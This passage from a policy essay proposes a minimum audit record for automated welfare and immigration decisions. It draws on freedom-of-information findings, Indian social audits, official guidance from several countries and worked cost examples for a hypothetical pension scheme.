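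A person also cannot learn from a register whether software handled her own case, so without individual notice she may not know whether to appeal. *Between Niti and Nyaya* traces how American federal policy separated public inventories from individual notice. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories of AI systems and the right of appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that directive creates no enforceable right.

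### What freedom-of-information requests have uncovered

Once people know of a system, they can ask for its documents. At an event whose transcript mySociety published, Morgan Currie of the University of Edinburgh described 51 requests about automated fraud detection at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Members of the public had sent them through mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow. The DWP met seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information sought in the other four. When it refused, it mostly argued that disclosure would help fraudsters.

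The requests produced the names of five machine-learning models, some of the data behind them, and a fairness analysis of the first model, which scores people who apply for an advance on Universal Credit, the main British benefit. The analysis showed that the model flagged people with some legally protected characteristics more often than others. In all cases but one, the department refused to release its data protection assessments until the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, so what the public learned depended on requesters with the time and know-how to persist.

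Journalists have sometimes obtained the system itself. Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, said at the same event that his team spent a year and a half obtaining the code of a model that Rotterdam used to predict welfare fraud. The team tested it and found that it discriminated against women, parents, people on lower incomes and people with a migration background. No appeal could have established this, because each claimant would have seen only her own score. English courts have also occasionally forced disclosure. In a 2018 case about lawyers' fees, the High Court called the Legal Aid Agency's refusal to reveal its calculator "untenable" (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020).

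They call such methods piecemeal and expensive, and warn that a request may reveal a problem only after the system has affected thousands of people. They add that some secrecy results from bad record-keeping, when nobody kept the documents or the official who knew about them has left. A good register would make requests easier. Geiger explained that in Britain a requester can ask an open question, such as what a program is called, while in the Netherlands a requester has to name a document. If each entry listed the system's contract, staff manual, impact assessment and test results by title, a requester could ask for them by name, and an agency that had never written one of them would have to leave a visible blank.

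### Reading the records aloud in Indian villages

All these methods compare records with other records, or depend on a few determined people. India has tried involving everyone a record describes. In the 1990s the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, a workers' and farmers' organisation in Rajasthan, began holding public hearings about government building work. Activists obtained the muster rolls, which list the labourers on a project and their pay, and read them out to the village. Villagers could then say that they had never worked on the project, that a man on the list had died years before, or that nobody had built the dam.

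The National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005, which promised rural households paid work, required such "social audits". Andhra Pradesh went furthest, training people from labourers' families to take the official records door to door, compare them with what workers remembered, and present the differences at an open meeting that officials attended.

The method tests whether records match what happened, which an auditor in an office usually cannot do. A forged muster roll can have every box filled in and every signature in place, and a hash chain would preserve it unchanged. Villagers can reject it without technical skill if they have a list in their own language and somebody reads it aloud to those who cannot read.

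Exposing irregularities does not always lead to their correction. The economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen studied repeated audits in Andhra Pradesh and found that the audits were good at detecting irregularities, but the total number did not fall over time and the state recovered little of the missing money. People may also keep quiet if the man who falsified the list is their landlord or controls their next job. The audits were most useful as evidence, but an official still had to act on it.

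The pension scheme could borrow the method for its list of supposed deaths. If its 400,000 pensioners live in 400 villages, the 5,580 people flagged in the first month come to about 14 names a village, of whom about five are alive. A clerk could read out 14 names at a village meeting in a few minutes, and some of the five might be present. Neighbours generally know when someone has died, and families seldom need to hide a death. The scheme could not do the same with incomes or illnesses, which neighbours may not know and have no right to hear, and the Home Office could not do it with asylum claims.

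## The minimum record and what it costs

The minimum record is the smallest set of entries that lets a person contest a decision and an auditor check it. It has to be short, because an agency with poor files and little money won't keep a long one. For example, the clerk who reads out 14 names at a village meeting needs a list showing which death the software attributed to each person, and many agencies do not keep even that.

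Brandes tested each of the ten questions for a decision record by leaving it out, and the same test works for a whole audit trail. If Mrs K or the auditor could not proceed without an entry, the minimum record should include it. The record can leave out the time an officer spent on a case, because an auditor learns more by having a second official decide a sample of cases again.

### Seven entries for each decision

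| Entry | Question it answers | Who writes it, and when | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive data, with the source and age of each item | What did the agency rely on, and how good was it? | Software, as it reads the data | A tribunal sees only today's register, which a clerk has since corrected |
| Rule or model version | Which rule applied that day? | Software, during the same run | A West Bengal voter cannot tell whether the age limit was 45 years or 50 |
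| Output | What did the software produce? | Software, before anyone acts on it | Nobody can tell whether an asylum summary left out a threat |
| Person deciding, or "none" | Who answers for the decision? | Software, from the login | An agency credits an examiner with a fraud finding that software made, as in Michigan |
| Reason | Why do these facts justify this outcome? | The official, before the decision takes effect, or software if a fixed rule decided | The scheme tells Mrs K in June that it had doubted her identity all along |
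| Notice | Did the person hear of it, and when? | Mailing software on dispatch, and a clerk if the letter comes back | An agency takes money from a woman who never got its letters |
| Route of appeal, and the result | Where can she object, and what came of it? | Software in the letter, and the appeal body afterwards | Lawyers argue for months about who filed the appeals |

To show the age of a piece of data, the record needs two dates, when the fact was true and when somebody recorded it. If the agency doesn't know one of them, it should enter "unknown". Every decision gets a record, including those that nobody challenges, because an auditor has to sample from all of them.

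*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a claim is auditable only when somebody has fixed four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records are required and who must write them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Suppose the pension scheme claims that it gave at least 30 days' written notice to everyone whose pension it stopped in March. The auditor needs that version of the policy, the stop instructions for March, and the printing contractor's list of letters sent. The claim holds if a letter went out at least 30 days before each stop. If the contractor has lost the list, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

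### Four entries for each system

| Entry | Question it answers | Who writes it, and when | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal authority | What is the software for, and which law allows it? | The manager who orders it, before the agency buys or builds it | Officials stop payments on the strength of data that could justify only an enquiry |
| Tests | How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Someone who did not build it, before launch and after each change | Nobody knows how many people on the list of the dead are alive |
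| Changes | What was different that day? | Whoever makes the change, before it takes effect | An agency extends its travel data from one year to five without noticing, as HMRC did |
| Owner | Who can stop it? | The head of the agency, before launch and whenever the owner leaves | A clerk who sees living people on the list has nobody to tell |

These four entries fit on a page or two for a simple program, and one copy covers every case. They include the legal authority because a programmer can correctly implement a rule that has no basis in law. A manager required to cite a section of the law authorizing Robodebt's averaging would have had trouble finding one.

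### An order for an agency that can do only a few things

The purpose and the owner take an afternoon to write down, so any agency can start with those. An agency whose software is already running should then add the rest in this order:

1. Send the person a letter before acting, and keep a copy.
2. Copy the decisive data, with their source and age.
3. Record the rule version and the output, and date every change.
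4. Record who decided and, where that person used judgement, why.
5. Check a random sample of cases against outside evidence.

The letter comes first because it can stop a wrong decision before it does harm, even when the agency's file is too thin to reveal the mistake. It also covers several entries in the record, since it contains a short reason and the route of appeal, and its date is proof of notice. The replies provide a rough test of the list's accuracy. If 1,500 of the 5,580 flagged pensioners turn up alive at a branch, the manager knows that at least about 27% of the list is wrong.

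The data come second because a register that keeps only current values loses the old ones, whereas a programmer can often find an old version of the matching program. A sample check can wait longest because an auditor who has the data can still do it a year later, though some people will have moved or died by then.

Canada's visa office shows why records for auditors should not come first. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official impact assessment of the software that sorts visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment lists audit trails, change logs, bias tests and a log of overrides, and repeatedly notes that many of these are not public. Refused applicants get standard phrases. One man reported having C$1,500 for a planned layover of about four hours in Canada. None of the logs could help him when the refusal described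 his finances as insufficient, and his friend asked strangers online whether that sum was not enough.

This order has two exceptions. An agency that has not launched its software should begin with the test, because it may decide not to launch after seeing the result. When a decision is mostly a matter of judgement, as with an asylum claim, the reason should move up to second place. The reason can wait when a decision follows a fixed rule, because the same reason applies to everyone on the list.

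### Grants need less, and accusations need more

| Decision | What the agency should keep |
|---|---|
| Granting a claim in full | The first four entries, all of which software can write |
| Refusing a claim, or granting less than the person asked for | All seven |
| Stopping a payment | All seven, with the letter sent and time to reply before the money stops |
| Recovering money | The same, plus the calculation for each payment period and proof that she received the money |
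| Accusing someone of fraud | The same, plus the evidence of intent and a note of what she said when an official asked her |

Few people contest a grant, so writing a reason for each one would waste effort. Auditors still need the data to find people who were paid by mistake, and the agency needs it to recover the money. A partial grant belongs in the second row because the agency has denied the rest of the claim.

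The last two rows are demanding because the facts are harder to establish. A yearly income figure cannot support a debt for one fortnight, and an unanswered questionnaire is not evidence that somebody lied. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also calls for more scrutiny of decisions that could seriously hurt people than of short-term decisions that an agency can easily reverse. For the more harmful decisions, it says agencies should plan in advance how to correct errors.

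### How official guidance compares

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide ends with a checklist of just over 100 boxes, none of them mandatory. It covers most of the entries above, including notice before the decision, old versions of the rules, and an audit trail that users cannot alter. It also includes some items that the minimum leaves out, such as a log of everyone who has viewed a file. An agency that met every item would have a better trail than the minimum provides, but the list is unranked, so a small agency cannot tell which five to do first.

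The checklist has no box for the source and age of each piece of data. The nearest one covers whether the agency has a strategy for outdated or unreliable data. According to the main text, old data can enter a decision through fields that the software fills in automatically, and the system should prompt staff to update doubtful data before deciding. In a country with thin records, that advice should become a compulsory entry. The guide also doesn't specify how long to keep records.

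The Ombudsman's advice is better than the minimum in one respect, because the Ombudsman wants agencies to plan before launch how they would repair a large error, for example by suspending decisions, making them again or waiving debts. HMRC repaired its Child Benefit checks only after it had suspended payments to thousands of eligible families. A system's owner could add such a plan to the system's page in a few lines.

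From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the kinds of personal information those decisions use. These descriptions cover the system as a whole, so they do not tell a person that software decided her case.

Canada grades systems on a four-level scale of likely impact and sets stricter duties for the higher levels. Only nine of the 65 risk questions on the visa software's assessment form invited a long answer. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* has since reported more detailed questions and more space to explain, following amendments in June 2025. The immigration department (IRCC) also publishes a table that is more useful to a claimant than a score, *Uses of technology across the department*, which lists what each tool does and how its rules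 work.

Finland comes closest to providing the entries for each system. A law in force since May 2023 requires agencies to disclose their automated procedures, and the patent and registration office (PRH) publishes a "deployment decision" for each of its procedures, including its conditions. But the law covers only decisions that software completes, not those that PRH's system drafts for an officer to finish. A claimant whose refusal began as a draft therefore gets less information than one whose case software decided alone.

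### What the record costs the pension scheme

Suppose the scheme makes two decisions a year about each of its 400,000 pensioners, one to set the new rate and one to confirm that payments should continue. At 5 kilobytes each, the 800,000 records take up 4 gigabytes a year, so several years' worth would fit on a memory stick. Scanning two half-megabyte pages for each of the 5,580 flagged cases would take about 5.6 gigabytes, more than a year of records for everybody.

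The flagged cases cost more because people have to work on them. The next table assumes that an officer costs $10 an hour and a letter $1.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An officer checks each case | 5,580 × 10 minutes = 930 hours | $9,300 |
| The officer writes a reason | 5,580 × 3 minutes = 279 hours | $2,790 |
| The scheme sends a letter first | 5,580 × $1 | $5,580 |
| Pensions continue for one more month | 3,600 dead pensioners × $100 | Up to $360,000 |

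Stopping 3,600 wrongly paid pensions saves $4.32 million in the first year. The written reasons cost less than a tenth of 1% of that, and all the items in the table together cost 9%. Almost all of the cost comes from waiting a month to ask people before stopping their pensions, so a manager who objects to the cost of the minimum record is objecting to that step.

The records save time in later months. If the scheme has noted which matches were false, it has to explain only about 270 new matches a month, which takes 13.5 hours. Without those notes, the software flags the same 1,980 living people again along with the new matches, and explaining them all takes 112.5 hours.

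These figures exclude the work of changing old software to write the entries. An agency that can't change its program can instead save a copy of both input files before each run. If a line for one pensioner takes half a kilobyte, the payment list takes 200 megabytes a month. With the saved files and the old program, an auditor can reconstruct every match.

### Privacy and how long to keep records

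A store of records about poor people's lives is tempting to thieves and other agencies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman calls a consolidated store a "honey pot" and warns that police and other bodies may ask for its contents. Chappidi and colleagues add that organisations unsure of what they will need tend to collect widely and narrow down later, which conflicts with the data protection principles of collecting little and deleting promptly. Only 18% of respondents to their survey agreed that the possible reuse of records was a concern in their own record-keeping. The Dutch tax authority paid a fine for keeping data on second nationality that it no longer needed.

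The minimum record answers part of this objection because it consists mostly of facts the agency already holds. It need not include whole bank statements or medical files. An officer who has seen a payslip can record its date, employer and amount and then return it, at least when the facts are not in dispute.

An agency needs to set a date for deleting records, and a sensible rule is that it may rely on a decision only as long as it keeps the record. If the scheme deletes the data behind a grant after three years, it gives up claims for overpayments older than that. Otherwise only the pensioner would still need papers, as in Robodebt. The scheme should keep records of adverse decisions until the time for appeal and any court action has passed. If that takes six years, it holds about 24 gigabytes. It should keep the record behind a finding of fraud for as long as the finding stays on file.

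After clearing a suspicion, the scheme has to record that Mrs K is not the woman in death entry 5531, or it will flag her again. That record needs only her number and the entry's number. The scheme can delete everything else about the match once the time for complaints has passed and an auditor has drawn a sample.

Another office can still misuse a minimum record. A health office that learns "pension stopped" may cancel a card, even if the record includes a note on its limits. The agency should send other offices only the fact they need and keep a list of those offices so it can notify them when it corrects a mistake.

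### Staff time, fraud and delay

Software can fill in most of the minimum record. Officers have to write reasons, but only for decisions that go against somebody. Writing reasons can take less time than reviewing decisions later. Michigan reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. At three minutes each, writing reasons would have taken about 3,140 hours, while a 15-minute review of each finding would have taken about 15,700. Writing reasons might also have prevented some of the errors, since officers asked to justify a finding that a claimant had lied would often have had nothing to write. But officers with a backlog may paste in a standard sentence, and respondents to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues reported that coworkers evaded record-keeping. So an agency should ask for few entries and check a sample of them for quality.

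Fraudsters could in principle learn from the records how to avoid detection, but secrecy does not stop people from trying to work out the rules. Visa applicants on Reddit guessed at approval thresholds, asked how much money to show in the bank, and told each other which documents had worked. The study drew on 3,227 posts from five forums, and only about one in twenty concerned visitor visas. It cannot show how many applicants cheated or whether the guesses were right, but it suggests that unexplained refusals leave both honest and dishonest people relying on rumours.

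An agency can also separate information that is safe to disclose from information that would help people commit fraud. Mrs K needs the data about her and the rule that ended her pension, and neither would help anyone hide a death. Claimants could try to stay just below a fraud model's threshold if they knew it, so the scheme could withhold it from them and show it to the tribunal and the auditor. Once an investigation leads to a decision against a claimant, she should see the evidence, because the threshold no longer matters to her case.

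The minimum record adds almost no delay to a grant, because it requires almost nothing for one and software writes the entries in the same second as the decision. Checks, which are separate from the record, can delay a grant, and that is serious for people with no other income. But an agency can often pay while the checks run. Suppose 1,000 people claim a $100 monthly pension, 5% of them are ineligible, and a check takes two months. Paying everyone in the meantime costs $10,000 in wrong payments. Making everyone wait withholds $190,000 from the 950 eligible people until the check ends.

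### Letting software grant but never refuse

Some agencies could not meet even this minimum, perhaps because their registers are empty or nobody can change the software. They could follow a simpler rule, under which software may grant a claim but only an official may refuse one.

*AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note from Canada's immigration department (IRCC) for its minister, states that no automated system may refuse an application or recommend refusal to an officer. Models approve the eligibility part of routine visitor visa and spousal applications, and officers decide the rest. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. According to the impact assessment, officers handling visitor visas do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis.

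Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has let its software settle a request for review only if it approves the customer's claim. An official must issue any adverse decision. Finland's general law is more permissive and, according to the pension insurer Varma, lets agencies automate any decision that does not require individual consideration. Finland's Legal Register Centre tells people when software has decided their case and lets them request a review of a negative decision.

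That general model depends on people asking for a review. In Michigan only about one fraud finding in 14 was appealed, so a right of review alone would have left most of the errors uncorrected. The grant-only rule also protects people who never open their letters. It suits incomplete registers, such as Brazil's record of rural work, and it is easy to audit, since one search will show whether the software has refused anybody.

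The rule's drawback is that people whom the software does not approve have to wait for an officer. Suppose 50,000 applications are waiting and officers decide 1,000 a week, so the last applicant waits 50 weeks. If software approves 30,000 of them at once, officers finish the other 20,000 in 20 weeks, and everybody gains. If the agency then cuts its officers by 60%, the last applicant waits 50 weeks again. The people left in the queue will often be those with the thinnest files. An agency that adopts the rule should therefore publish how long people wait for an officer's decision.

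Wrong grants cost money as well. If a check costs $10 and a wrong pension of $100 a month runs for a year before anyone finds it, automatic granting costs more than checking once more than 0.8% of the grants are wrong. IRCC's note gives no figure for wrong approvals. A wrong grant can also turn into a debt, which can be worse than a refusal for people who have already spent the money. The rule is safe only if it also bars software from demanding repayment.

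An official's signature does not supply missing evidence either, and an official who refuses people from a thin file without keeping a record does no better than software would. Mario Bellissimo, an immigration lawyer, told Daily Hive about refusal reasons with exactly the same timestamp as the application's processing, which made him doubt that anyone had properly reviewed it. IRCC maintains that its tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. One matching timestamp does not prove Bellissimo right, but he could raise the question only because the system had recorded the time.

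A third possibility is to keep software out of such decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises state governments for planning how to use AI before asking whether they should. Landau and colleagues want every system to have an "off-ramp", a way for the agency to stop using it if people turn out to be unable to contest its decisions. For poorer countries, *From promise to practice*, by the IGC, a research centre that advises governments, recommends starting with low-risk internal work. In the IGC's test with Zambia's statistics agency, a language model sorted survey answers into industries and broad occupations better than human coders did, and could save about 130 working days a year. The pension scheme could similarly use software to find pensioners with no full date of birth, so that clerks can ask for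 it when those pensioners next collect their money. This would reduce errors in later matches.

The grant-only rule is a good default for software that works from thin records, but it cannot replace the minimum record, because officials who refuse people still have to justify their decisions. The scheme could use both. Its software would keep paying pensions and flagging possible deaths, and an officer would write to each person flagged and record the reason before stopping a pension. If Mrs K's pension had stopped anyway, the software could restart it as soon as a clerk had seen her papers, without an officer's approval.
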